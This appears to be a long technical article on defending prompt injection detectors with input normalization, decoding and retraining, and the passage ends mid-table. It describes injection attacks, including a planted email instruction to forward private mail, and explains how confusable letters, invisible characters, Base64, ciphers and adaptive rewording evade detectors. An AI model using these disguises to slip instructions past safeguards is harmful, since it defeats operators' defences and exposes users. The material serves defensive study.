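# Hardening Prompt Injection Detectors with Input Normalization and Adversarial Training Data

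## What does an injection detector read, and why does altered text get past it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of the operator's instructions. The attack works because developers join the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any fetched documents into one string, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. The programmer Simon Willison traces the attack to this joining of trusted instructions and untrusted input, which also causes SQL injection, a much older attack on databases.

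The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in a web page, email or document that the application later retrieves, often harming a user who only asked for a summary. For instance, an email assistant might obey instructions in a stranger's message and forward the user's private mail to the sender.

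A jailbreak tries to make a model produce output that its developer has restricted, and sources differ on whether it counts as prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security non-profit OWASP's list of risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Willison (2024) holds that the two are different. Meta, which publishes a widely used family of detectors, names them as separate categories and trains one classifier on both.

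The distinction matters because much of the evidence on disguised text comes from jailbreak guards and from content guards, which are classifiers that look for harmful subject matter. An injected order to forward an email contains none. On *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, Meta's content guard Llama Guard 3-1B caught 42% of the attacks. Findings about how a disguise disturbs a classifier's input probably carry over from one kind of guard to another, since the guards work in much the same way, but catch rates do not.

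### From characters to a verdict

An injection detector checks text before it reaches a language model, called the protected model. In the set-up that Shire and Kim describe, the detector reads one string, with no memory of earlier requests and no feedback from the protected model, and either blocks the string or forwards it unmodified.

An injection detector first uses a tokenizer to cut the text into tokens, the units from a fixed vocabulary that a neural network takes as input. A classifier then turns the sequence of tokens into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software compares that score with a threshold. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for its current detectors, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a sentence that orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions scores 1.000. At the common threshold of 0.5, only the first text passes. These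 detectors accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel.

The score measures something narrower than the word "injection" suggests. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the detector labels a text malicious only if it explicitly attempts to override prior instructions, whether or not the attack would succeed or do harm. The previous version had a separate label for text that might cause unintended instruction-following, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful.

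That choice lets some attacks through even when their text is not disguised. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the hand-written pattern rules of prompt-shield, his open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides but only 35 to 45% of subtle indirect injections, whose planted instructions contain no override words. A trained classifier may do better, but normalizing characters cannot help with an attack whose characters were never altered.

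### One word, three spellings

Byte-pair encoding, one of the most common ways to build a tokenizer, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a training corpus, so frequent words end up as one token and rare strings stay in pieces. The word "calendar" is common enough that many vocabularies will hold it as a single token.

If the first Latin a (code point U+0061) in "calendar" is replaced with its Cyrillic confusable, а (U+0430), the resulting "cаlendar" looks the same on screen. But in UTF-8, the usual encoding, the Latin letter takes one byte and the Cyrillic letter two, and the word no longer matches the vocabulary entry for "calendar". The tokenizer has to build it from fragments, perhaps a "c", something for the Cyrillic letter and then pieces for the rest. Inserting a zero-width space, a character with a code point but no visible width, also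 splits the word by adding three bytes in the middle. One unusual character can even become several tokens, because a byte-level tokenizer may cut inside the character, as *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) illustrates with GPT-2's tokenizer.

Look-alike characters also cause errors in software that uses no machine learning. *Data interference* (2025), a study of word-counting programs used by linguists, found that two of the programs listed 18 look-alikes of one capital letter as 18 different word types.

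Some disguises change the token sequence more than others. In an extreme case from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a simple letter-shift cipher raises the number of tokens GPT-4o's tokenizer produces for a 613-character English passage from 128 to 294, though the passage stays the same length. The average token shrinks from 4.8 characters to 2.1, and a defender can measure this change without understanding the text.

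The classifier learned in training to associate certain tokens, in certain orders, with the label "malicious", and the altered text no longer contains those tokens. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a similar effect in classifiers that detect machine-written prose: look-alike letters lowered detection, which the paper attributes to common tokens becoming rare or unknown ones. A low score on altered text is therefore weak evidence that the text is safe. Meta has tried to fix part of the problem by modifying the tokenizer to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens.

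### Why the protected model can still follow the text

The attack often still works on the protected model, even though that model receives the same broken tokens. NIST's term for the reason is mismatched generalization. Developers train a model's abilities on an enormous range of text and its safety behaviour on a much smaller one, so the model may understand an input that its safety training doesn't cover. NIST applies the idea to refusals within one model. The mismatch is likely to be wider with a separate detector such as Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large model's size, and was trained on different text. Zychlinski and Kainan also point to the difference in training data as a cause.

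*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested several models on grade-school maths problems altered with typos, shuffled letters and inserted characters. Under the milder settings, Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, still solved 81.5% of the problems with shuffled letters and 61.6% of those with typos. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have also documented several frontier models that process certain invisible characters, which virtually no font displays, as ordinary text.

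In the maths results, though, heavier damage to the text lowered accuracy further, so text altered enough to confuse any detector may also be too garbled for the protected model to act on. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector lets it through, and deliberately leave out what the protected model does next. Most detector studies share this limit, so their miss rates are best read as an upper bound on harm from the texts they tested.

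Altered text does not always get past a detector. Shire and Kim collected 405 attacks disguised by replacing letters with digits or look-alike characters, or by inserting zero-width characters. Two off-the-shelf injection detectors caught 90.6% and 97.0% of them, slightly more than the 85.8% and 94.4% they caught on the full test. One possible reason is that some of these disguises change only keywords, so the classifier can still use the rest of the sentence. Whether a given disguise helps attacks evade detection has to be measured for each detector.

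### Four families of change

A transformation family is a class of text changes that preserve meaning for the protected model. NIST sorts these changes into encodings, character changes, word changes, and changes to the whole prompt, such as translation. The grouping below differs slightly because it is based on what a defender could do about each family before the scan.

| Family | What changes | "Calendar" after the change | Possible repair of the input |
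| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character changes | Single characters: confusables, invisible characters, digits for letters | cаlendar (Cyrillic а) | Normalization, a fixed rewriting that maps many encodings of a text to one form |
| Encodings and ciphers | The whole string, by a reversible rule | Y2FsZW5kYXI= (Base64) | A decoding pass, which finds encoded text and turns it back into plain text |
| Other languages | The language | Kalender (German) | Translation into the detector's best language |
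| Rewording | The choice of words | the list of this month's dates | None with a fixed rule |

The last row matters more than its size suggests. Normalization and decoding rely on a written rule for how the text was disguised, or at least a table of equivalents, and no such rule exists for a paraphrase. The reworded sentence is ordinary text, so a detector that misses it can improve only by learning more about what attacks mean.

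### What the numbers mean

A detector's recall is the share of attacks it catches. At 90% recall, it misses one attack in ten, meaning it labels the malicious text benign. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign texts it blocks. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also blocks more benign text.

A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at which it was measured. In Meta's comparison on a private jailbreak benchmark, the first and second versions of Prompt Guard scored almost equally well at ranking attacks above harmless texts across all thresholds (0.987 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect). But when the threshold was set to block 1% of benign texts, the first version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second caught 97.5%.

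Even a 1% false positive rate can be high when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 texts are attacks, a detector with the second version's rates would catch about 98 of them and block 999 harmless texts, so roughly ten of every eleven blocked texts would be harmless. The harmless texts most at risk are those that resemble attacks, such as a security manual that describes one.

The choice of test changes the numbers just as much. Prompt Guard 2 scored 97.5% on Meta's benchmark but caught 36.9% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's test. The figures are compatible because Shire and Kim ran it at the default threshold of 0.5, and only 29% of the injections in their collection are direct overrides, the one kind it is built to flag. Either number alone would badly mislead someone choosing a detector.

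Both of these tests were static, meaning they used a fixed set of attacks made without reference to the detector. Shire and Kim explicitly assume an attacker who draws from a fixed pool, receives no feedback and does not adapt. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to the defence. Munirathinam assumes an attacker who has the detector's source code, thresholds and published benchmark results, which is realistic for open-source tools.

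He then tried this on one of his own detectors, which compares a text with known attacks and tolerates synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after an attacker who knew its synonym table revised them. With so few cases, the true detection rate after adaptation could still be as high as about 14%, but it almost certainly fell. In a second trial, the detection rate of another of his detectors fell from 100% to zero, while prompt-shield's full set of detectors caught all 20 of the same texts. The attacker had adapted only to the one detector, so this result does not show how well the full set would hold up against someone targeting it.

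NIST concludes that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, because new defences often look very powerful but fail quickly against attacks nobody foresaw.

### Two places to intervene

A defender can counter altered text by normalizing the input or by changing the detector's training data. Normalization rewrites the text before it is tokenized, so that "cаlendar" spelled with a Cyrillic "а" becomes the Latin "calendar" and the classifier receives familiar tokens. This needs no retraining and helps any detector, including a list of patterns, but it only undoes changes that someone anticipated. The other approach is to train the classifier on correctly labeled disguised attacks, produced either by data augmentation (adding altered copies of existing examples) or by a generator that searches for texts the current detector misses. Retraining can help the classifier catch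 paraphrases, which no fixed rule can do, though it may also make the classifier flag harmless text that looks odd.

Evaluating each measure means finding out how much of a known gap it closes, in recall regained and in legitimate text wrongly blocked, and whether the gap stays closed once attackers switch to a different family of changes or begin to adapt. There is much less evidence on the second question.

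## What does Unicode normalization repair?

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point, often allows more than one spelling of the same text. The letter é can be a single code point (U+00E9) or a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0065, U+0301). The two look the same to readers, but a tokenizer receives different bytes. The Unicode Consortium publishes fixed rules for converting such spellings into one, so that programs can compare texts reliably.

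Fully cleaning an injection detector's input takes four steps: applying a normalization form (NFC or the stronger NFKC), removing invisible characters, folding confusables, and folding case. Each step repairs something the others miss.

### NFC and NFKC

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike, as the two spellings of é do. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, because the strings represent the same abstract character but may look different. The ligature ﬁ is compatibility equivalent to the letters f and i, the single-character Roman numeral Ⅳ to the letters IV, and the wide Ｃ of East Asian typesetting to an ordinary C.

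NFC (Normalization Form C) merges only canonically equivalent strings, while NFKC also merges compatibility-equivalent ones. Both first break every character into its parts, as far as Unicode's tables allow. NFC uses only the canonical entries in those tables, while NFKC also uses the compatibility entries, so only NFKC breaks up the ligature ﬁ. Both then sort combining marks into a fixed order, so a letter with one dot above and one below comes out the same whichever dot the writer typed first. Finally, they recombine letters and marks into single characters where Unicode permits. This step never rebuilds a ligature, so NFKC turns "ofﬁce" into six ordinary letters.

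Two properties make the forms useful for defence. Equivalent strings always have the same normalized form (uniqueness), and normalizing a text twice gives the same result as normalizing it once (idempotence).

Neither form changes text that contains only ASCII characters (the 128 basic letters, digits, punctuation marks and control codes). NFKC therefore doesn't harm plain English, but it also doesn't undo disguises built from ASCII alone, such as digits in place of letters or extra spaces.

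If a program normalizes two strings separately and then joins them, the result may not be normalized, because an accent at the start of the second string can attach to the last letter of the first. Splitting a normalized string is safe because every piece remains normalized. A developer should therefore assemble the text that the detector will read, normalize it whole, and then split it into the 512-token segments that a detector like Prompt Guard 2 accepts.

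### Invisible characters, look-alikes and case

NFKC leaves zero-width spaces in place because a zero-width space is not a variant of any other character. It also leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin a, although they look alike. Both need separate steps. *Prompt normalization & confusables*, the documentation for Laravel AI Guardrails, a package that screens prompts in web applications, gives a typical order: NFKC, removal of invisible and control characters, folding of confusables, and case folding. The second step deletes characters such as zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and Unicode's "tag" characters, but keeps tabs and line breaks.

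Folding uses a table to replace each confusable character with the one it resembles. The best-known table comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), which uses it to compute a "skeleton" for any string. To compute a skeleton, a program decomposes the string (with NFD, which is NFC without the recombination), deletes characters that normally have no visible form, replaces each remaining character with its prototype from the table, and decomposes the string again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. For example, "paypal" in Latin letters and "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic а's have the same skeleton.

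Case folding maps uppercase and lowercase letters to one form. It should come after the table lookup, because some letters resemble each other only in uppercase. Cyrillic Н looks like Latin H, but lowercase н does not look like h, so lowercasing the text first would lose the match.

### One word through every step

The word below looks roughly like "Café" on screen, with a slightly wide C. Its six code points are a fullwidth C, a Cyrillic а, a zero-width space, an f, an e and a combining accent.

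| After this step | Code points | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | U+FF23 U+0430 U+200B U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 | |
| NFC | U+FF23 U+0430 U+200B U+0066 U+00E9 | e and its accent become é |
| NFKC | U+0043 U+0430 U+200B U+0066 U+00E9 | The wide C becomes an ordinary C |
| Removal of invisible characters | U+0043 U+0430 U+0066 U+00E9 | The zero-width space disappears |
| Folding of confusables | U+0043 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | Cyrillic а becomes Latin a |
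| Case folding | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | C becomes c |

After NFKC, the word looks correct to a human reader, but its second character is still the Cyrillic letter U+0430, so replacing it takes a separate step. In UTF-8, the input takes 12 bytes and the final "café" takes 5, the same 5 bytes the tokenizer would receive if someone typed the word in lower case.

The order of NFKC and the table also matters because the two sometimes disagree. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, lists the characters that the Consortium's table and NFKC map to different letters or digits. One is the long s (ſ) of eighteenth-century printing. NFKC turns "Congreſs" into "Congress", but the table would make it "Congrefs", because ſ looks like an f. The other 30 are styled versions of the capital I and the digits 0 and 1. Running NFKC first avoids the conflict, because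 it converts these characters before the table is applied. *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, also by paultendo, reports that the browser Chromium instead uses NFD when checking for confusables and the Rust programming language uses NFC, so a developer who copies either approach would still have the conflict.

### The invariance argument

Most evidence about detectors is statistical: a detector caught some share of some set of attacks. Normalization offers something stronger for the changes it covers. Let N be the whole chain of cleaning steps, x a text, t a change that somebody makes to the text, and f the detector, from tokenizer to verdict. Suppose that for every text x and every change t in some family,

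N(t(x)) = N(x).

Then

f(N(t(x))) = f(N(x)),

because f receives the same string in both cases and, being deterministic, returns the same answer. No change in the family can alter the verdict.

For NFKC, the premise holds because compatibility-equivalent texts have the same normalized form, so the family contains every replacement of a text by a compatibility equivalent. Removing invisible characters extends the family to insertions of any character on the removal list, and folding extends it to any substitution in the table. Combining changes doesn't help the attacker, because if t and s both belong to the family, then N(s(t(x))) = N(t(x)) = N(x). More attempts or full knowledge of the classifier's weights don't help either, since every attempt produces the same input to f. This is the only kind of protection in this field that an adaptive attack cannot weaken, as long as the attacker uses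 only changes in the family.

The premise has to hold for the whole chain, however, and steps that are sound on their own can break it in combination. For example, if an invisible character sits between an e and its accent, NFKC cannot combine the two. The next step removes the invisible character but leaves the e and accent separate, while the undisguised word contains é, so the detector receives two different strings. A final pass of NFC repairs this case, and the Consortium's skeleton procedure also ends with a second normalization. Developers can look for such faults without running a classifier by generating altered copies of ordinary sentences, cleaning them, and checking that each result is identical to the cleaned original.

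The conclusion also promises less than it may seem to. It says that a disguised text and its plain version get the same verdict, not that the verdict is right. If the detector misses an attack written in plain letters, it will miss every disguised copy as well. Nor does f(N(x)) have to equal f(x), since cleaning may alter the plain text too, and a classifier trained on ordinary mixed-case writing may score all-lowercase text differently. (Whether to clean the training data in the same way is a question about retraining.)

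### Where the guarantee ends

NFKC and case folding do not undo paraphrases, misspellings or shuffled letters, so they give no protection against these variants. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chain of NFKC, case folding and whitespace collapse merged none of the variants produced by a repeated-sampling attack.

An attacker can also combine changes that normalization removes with changes it does not. The changes that remain may still be enough to alter the detector's verdict.

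Confusable mapping repairs only the look-alike characters in its table, and no table is complete. The Unicode Consortium collected its pairs from volunteers, from programs that compared shapes across fonts, and from its own compatibility mappings. It concentrated on characters allowed in identifiers such as user names and domain names, describes the collection as ongoing, and notes that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention. The Laravel AI Guardrails package uses a much smaller table of common Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, and its documentation lists the remaining characters as a known limitation.

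The Consortium's table lists characters that look alike to people, and NFKC maps characters that are variants of one another, but neither identifies which characters a language model treats as the same letter. That third set determines whether the protected model can follow a disguised instruction. The three sets surely overlap a great deal, but a model may well understand a substitution between characters that look different to people, because its training data included text written that way.

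The Unicode Consortium guarantees that two versions of Unicode will normalize a string identically only if both versions include all its characters. A program with old Unicode data cannot fold a character added later. The confusables table has no stability guarantee, so a developer who stores known attack phrases as skeletons has to recompute them after each update.

### Measured recovery

Of the two studies with the clearest numbers, one tested detectors of machine-written text and the other tested a Polish content guard. Neither tested injection detectors.

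Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine AI-text detectors on 2,160 English documents, two thirds of them written by people. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of the human documents, then applied the same disguises to human and machine text. Their cleaning step removed zero-width characters, folded confusables with a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC.

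Zero-width characters caused opposite failures in different detectors. One detector, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, wrongly flagged 98.5% of the human documents containing them. Two trained classifiers had caught 23% and 24% of machine text but caught none after the characters were added. Injection detectors are usually trained classifiers, so the second failure is probably the closer analogy.

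Cleaning reduced the predictability detector's false positive rate from 0.985 to 0.010 and returned all nine detectors to at least their original detection rates at the original thresholds. It restored the original text byte for byte in 97% of the documents. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the original text.

The 97% figure applies to injection detectors better than the other figures do, because it measures the text, not the detector. Any deterministic classifier gives a restored text the same score as the original. The share might be lower for documents with more symbols or in other languages, since Shill and Nandi used only English text.

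Look-alike letters were harder to reverse. Cleaning restored only 31% of the documents exactly, because the disguise replaced the capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike, and the table of 47 pairs contained only the Greek one. Detection still recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector, but the invariance argument no longer applied to any document left with the Cyrillic letter. On a second set of documents, where the disguise swapped words as well as letters, recovery ranged from 16% to 91%.

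Shill and Nandi also tried a larger table, the Unicode Consortium's full list, with 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters. On the second set of documents, it reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters, against 61.8% for the small table, but detection did not improve accordingly. The full list also rewrote 15% of the undisguised documents in the main set, against 3% for the small table. It raised false positives on clean human text for four of the nine detectors, while the small table raised them for none. The full list causes these problems because it merges characters that are distinct in ordinary English. For instance, it maps both capital I and the digit 1 to lowercase l.

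Extra spaces required a separate step that collapsed each run of spaces into one. Adding this step to the cleaning restored detection to 90% or more for all nine detectors, but one produced slightly more false positives. Defenders who scan source code would have to be careful with this step, because indentation affects meaning in some programming languages.

The Polish study, *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), covers a wider range of disguises. It describes a 124-million-parameter classifier that labels text as hateful, vulgar, sexual, criminal or related to self-harm. The researchers disguised 520 Polish prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's predictions differed from those for the undisguised prompts, with and without a cleaning step.

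| Disguise | Predictions changed, no cleaning | Predictions changed, with cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several disguises at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Only the look-alike row tests Unicode folding. The invariance argument predicts the zero in that row when the table contains every substitution. Beyond Unicode normalization, the cleaning step also reverses digit-for-letter spelling, repairs spacing and collapses repeated letters. Those repairs involve guesswork, because a 1 in the middle of a word might stand for an i or an l, and some predictions remained changed after cleaning. To limit the damage, the program leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. It does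 not try to restore missing accents, so the result in the missing-accent row did not change.

These numbers overstate how well the method works, as Górski and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote both the disguises and the program that reverses them, and the classifier had already seen three of the six disguises during training. They call the measurement a partly closed loop that covers the disguises they can generate, but not an adaptive attacker.

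A like-for-like test of normalization against prompt injection would run one detector at one threshold on the same attacks in three forms (plain, disguised, and disguised then cleaned), along with benign texts treated the same way. None of the works cited here reports such a test. The possible gain also depends on how many attacks the disguise hides from the detector. In Shire and Kim's test, the two off-the-shelf detectors missed only about 38 and 12 of the character-disguised attacks, so perfect cleaning could have recovered no more than that.

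### What normalization damages

In *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), for Unicode 18.0, the Unicode Consortium still warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it can remove distinctions that matter to the text's meaning.

Mathematical notation is the clearest example of NFKC changing what text means. NFKC turns the superscript in 2⁵ into an ordinary digit, so 32 becomes 25. It breaks ¼ into a 1, a slash and a 4, so 1¼ cups in a recipe becomes 11⁄4 cups. Mathematicians also use bold and double-struck letters to name different objects, and NFKC replaces them all with plain letters. The value of a number probably doesn't matter to an injection detector, but the detector may well score a page of normalized formulas differently from the original page it was trained on.

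Removing invisible characters does more harm outside English, because some languages need them. The zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting, and the zero-width joiner signals that a connected form should be used. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, removing the non-joiner from a Persian word changes its meaning from "a letter" to "names". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner. In Sinhala, deleting the joiner from "Sri Lanka" changes the first letter cluster to a form the Consortium calls unacceptable.

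Emoji depend on the same characters. The emoji for a woman astronaut consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a rocket, and a program that strips joiners leaves a woman next to a rocket. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters, so removing them leaves three identical black flags.

To preserve text in scripts that need joiners, the Consortium allows them only in certain contexts. Its rules permit a non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either a joiner or a non-joiner after the sign that suppresses a vowel in many Indic scripts. Neither context occurs between two Latin letters, so a program that follows the rules still removes every joiner hidden in an English word. The rules are looser than necessary for some languages. In Tamil, for example, most of the sequences they permit look the same with or without the joiner. The rules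 were also written for identifiers, so a developer would need a separate exception for emoji.

Folding confusables causes the most trouble for people who write in Cyrillic or Greek. Shill and Nandi's small table turns the Russian word рот ("mouth") into "poт", with two Latin letters and one Cyrillic. When a whole page of Russian is folded this way, the classifier receives fragments much like those in text an attacker has disguised, which is the problem folding was meant to solve. The Unicode Consortium says that its own skeletons look like "a hodgepodge of different scripts" and should not be used to normalize identifiers. They are an intermediate form for checking whether two strings match.

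A more careful program folds only words that mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium defines a test that lists the scripts each character can belong to and calls the string mixed if no script is common to all of them. The test allows for writing systems that normally combine scripts, so a Japanese word written in two of them counts as a single script. The program therefore leaves ordinary Russian intact but still folds a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter. However, it may rewrite names that mix scripts on purpose, such as Toys-Я-Us and HλLF-LIFE. It also misses English words spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "ѕсоре" for "scope", because they count as a single script.

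Developers can spare users much of this damage by cleaning only a copy of the prompt. The Laravel AI Guardrails package folds characters only for matching and leaves the stored prompt as the user wrote it. A Persian speaker's message then reaches the protected model with its joiners intact, unless the changes to the copy cause the detector to block it.

Scanning both the original and the cleaned copy, and blocking the text if either scores above the threshold, protects against a different error. Folding might scramble an attack in ordinary Russian so that the cleaned copy slips through, but the detector still scores the original. A weaker form of the invariance argument still holds, since a disguise inside the family cannot push the higher of the two scores below f(N(x)). The drawback is that each harmless text has a second chance of being blocked. Shill and Nandi's false-accusation figures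 don't show how large that chance is for Persian, Hindi or Russian, because every document in their study was in English.

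## What does decoding hidden text before the scan recover?

Base64 encodes data as ordinary ASCII characters, so Unicode normalization leaves "Y2FsZW5kYXI=", the Base64 form of "calendar", unchanged. The detector receives "calendar" only if the defender decodes the string before the scan.

### The decoding loop

A full decoding pass has five steps:

1. Search the text for spans that could be encoded.
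2. Try to decode each one.
3. Keep the result only if it is readable text.
4. Repeat on the new version until nothing changes or the program reaches a limit on depth or size.
5. Run the detector on the original and on every decoded version, and block the text if any score passes the threshold.

Recognizing Base64 text is tricky because every letter of the English alphabet is also a Base64 character. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a filter for harmful prompts, gives a test that looks for any four consecutive Base64 characters, which nearly every English sentence contains. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) gives a stricter test that requires a minimum length, a minimum share of Base64 characters, and successful decoding.

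The third step removes most of the false candidates. The word "calendar" has eight letters, so it is a well-formed Base64 string, but it decodes to six bytes that are not valid UTF-8 text, and the program discards them. Very short spans can still decode to a few valid characters by accident. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) prepares JavaScript packages for malware scanners built on language models. It keeps decoded Base64 only if the result contains valid JavaScript, which a parser can check. English has no such parser, so a defender scanning natural language has to rely on a language detector or the share of printable characters.

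Some published decoders don't search for encoded spans. The formula in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection*, for example, decodes either the whole input or nothing. This works when a chat user submits one encoded prompt, but an indirect injection may be a single encoded line in a long email, which won't decode as a whole. An injection detector needs to decode only the encoded parts, as Reflex-Guard does.

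The fourth step deals with text that somebody encoded more than once. Here is "calendar" after two rounds of Base64:

| Version | Text | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | WTJGc1pXNWtZWEk9 | Decodes to text |
| After one round | Y2FsZW5kYXI= | Decodes to text |
| After two rounds | calendar | Decodes to invalid bytes, so the loop stops |

A program that decodes only once would give the detector the middle row, which is as unreadable as the first. Repeated decoding also helps when one decoder reveals text that another can decode. In an example from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, their program must join the pieces of a broken-up string before it can recognize the result as Base64.

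The decoding loop needs limits because an attacker can supply text with many layers of encoding or compressed data that expands enormously. CASHEWS stops after 20 rounds and caps decompressed output at 8 MiB. It may also run small parts of the suspicious code in a sandbox to recover hidden strings, so it is far slower than a Base64 decoder. On files of more than 25,000 tokens, the median decoding time was 17.8 seconds, and one file in ten took more than four minutes.

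When a step exceeds its limit, CASHEWS leaves the source unchanged and continues. An injection detector that did the same would scan the encoded text, probably give it a low score and let it through, so an attacker could bypass the decoder by exhausting the limit. Blocking every text that reaches the limit prevents this. It should rarely block harmless text, since harmless text with 20 layers of encoding must be very rare.

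### Why the original stays in the scan

The weaker form of the invariance argument, for scanning an original together with its cleaned copy, also applies to decoding if the loop recovers the plain text exactly. The program has to put the decoded text back where the encoded text was, because a detector may score a sentence differently on its own than inside an email.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, prove a related property for a scanner that checks merchants' product descriptions before a shopping agent processes them. Adding a check to the scanner never turns a blocked text into an accepted one, because the scanner returns the most severe result from all its checks (which they call channels).

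The property doesn't hold if the program replaces the original with the decoded version. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* does this, and so does DecipherGuard, described below. If the decoder mistakenly turns a plain attack into nonsense, the detector never receives the attack.

CASHEWS also replaces its input, with mixed results. On 512 large files, it lowered the share of malicious files missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. On the full set of 4,884 files, most of them small, one scanner built on GPT-5.6 Luna missed 9.5% of malicious files before rewriting and 13.2% after. CASHEWS also deletes and shortens code, so decoding may not have caused the increase. Still, the increase is a reason to add decoded versions to the input instead of replacing the original.

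### What the extra scans cost

Let a be the detector's false-positive rate on one version of a harmless text, and k the number of versions, counting the original. The chance that at least one version triggers a false alarm is at most ka, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is

1 − (1 − a)^k.

With a = 1% and k = 5, the upper limit is 5%, and the rate is 4.9% if errors on the versions are independent. If the detector makes the same mistake on every version, the rate stays at 1%. Versions of a long email that differ in one short span will probably get similar scores, so their errors should overlap heavily. A message encoded from start to finish shares almost nothing with its decoded copy, so errors on those two versions may overlap less.

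Few harmless texts have five versions, though. Suppose a share p of them contains something decodable and produces k versions, while the rest have only the original. The overall rate is then at most

a(1 + p(k − 1)).

With p = 2%, a = 1% and k = 5, that is 1.08%, which most operators could accept. The share p depends heavily on the traffic. Web pages often contain URL encoding, which writes a space in a link as "%20", so a URL decoder would produce a second version of many pages. Base64 images produce no extra versions, because they decode to binary data that fails the text check.

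This arithmetic assumes that a is the same for every version. A threshold that gives 1% on ordinary prose may not give 1% on decoded fragments, so a developer would have to measure that rate separately.

Ciphers are much harder to cover this way. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and nothing in the text marks it as encoded, so every text has 25 possible decryptions. Scanning all of them along with the original gives k = 26 for every user, and at a = 1% the independent case gives a false-positive rate of 23%. A practical decoder has to choose one candidate before the scan, for instance with a program that recognizes English.

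A defender can also keep the total false-positive rate at a by tightening the threshold until each version's rate is a/k, which is 0.2% for five versions if a is 1%. The detector then catches fewer attacks, including plain ones, which offsets part of the recall gained from decoding.

### DecipherGuard

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurement of decoding in *DecipherGuard*. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant is built on a language model. They started with LlamaGuard, specifically the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. Because it is a content guard, the changes in its recall are more informative than its absolute recall.

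DecipherGuard puts a decoding layer in front of LlamaGuard. The layer first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, a language detector that covers 75 languages checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, and if so, Google's translation service turns it into English. Otherwise the layer tries the Caesar shifts and stops at the first result that the language detector identifies as English. Ordinary English passes at shift zero and comes out unchanged.

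Normalization runs only once, so a prompt that decodes from Base64 into Zulu goes to LlamaGuard in Zulu. The published pseudocode also gives no output for a prompt that doesn't look English under any shift, which would include many French prompts. A developer who copies the code has to add a rule for these prompts, and the obvious one is to scan the original text.

The second part is fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which retrains a large model with little compute. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction AB, so the new matrix is W + AB. In LlamaGuard, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million entries. If A is 4,096 × 8 and B is 8 × 4,096, they have about 65,500 entries together. Across the model, Yang and colleagues trained around 4 million parameters, roughly 0.05% of the total, in 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

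The test set contained 1,879 harmful requests from four public datasets, 18,790 attack prompts made by altering each request with ten attack methods, and 2,000 harmless prompts. Five of the methods wrap the request in a fixed template such as a role-play, three encode or translate it (Base64, Caesar cipher, Zulu), and two hide it in program code. LlamaGuard caught 81.64% of the unaltered requests and 57.48% of the altered ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 76.64% and 39.19%, respectively.

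Yang and colleagues then tested each part of DecipherGuard alone. The paper gives two sets of numbers that don't match:

| Guard | Recall, results section | Recall, introduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard | 57.65% | 57.65% |
| LlamaGuard with decoding | 76.23% | about 76% |
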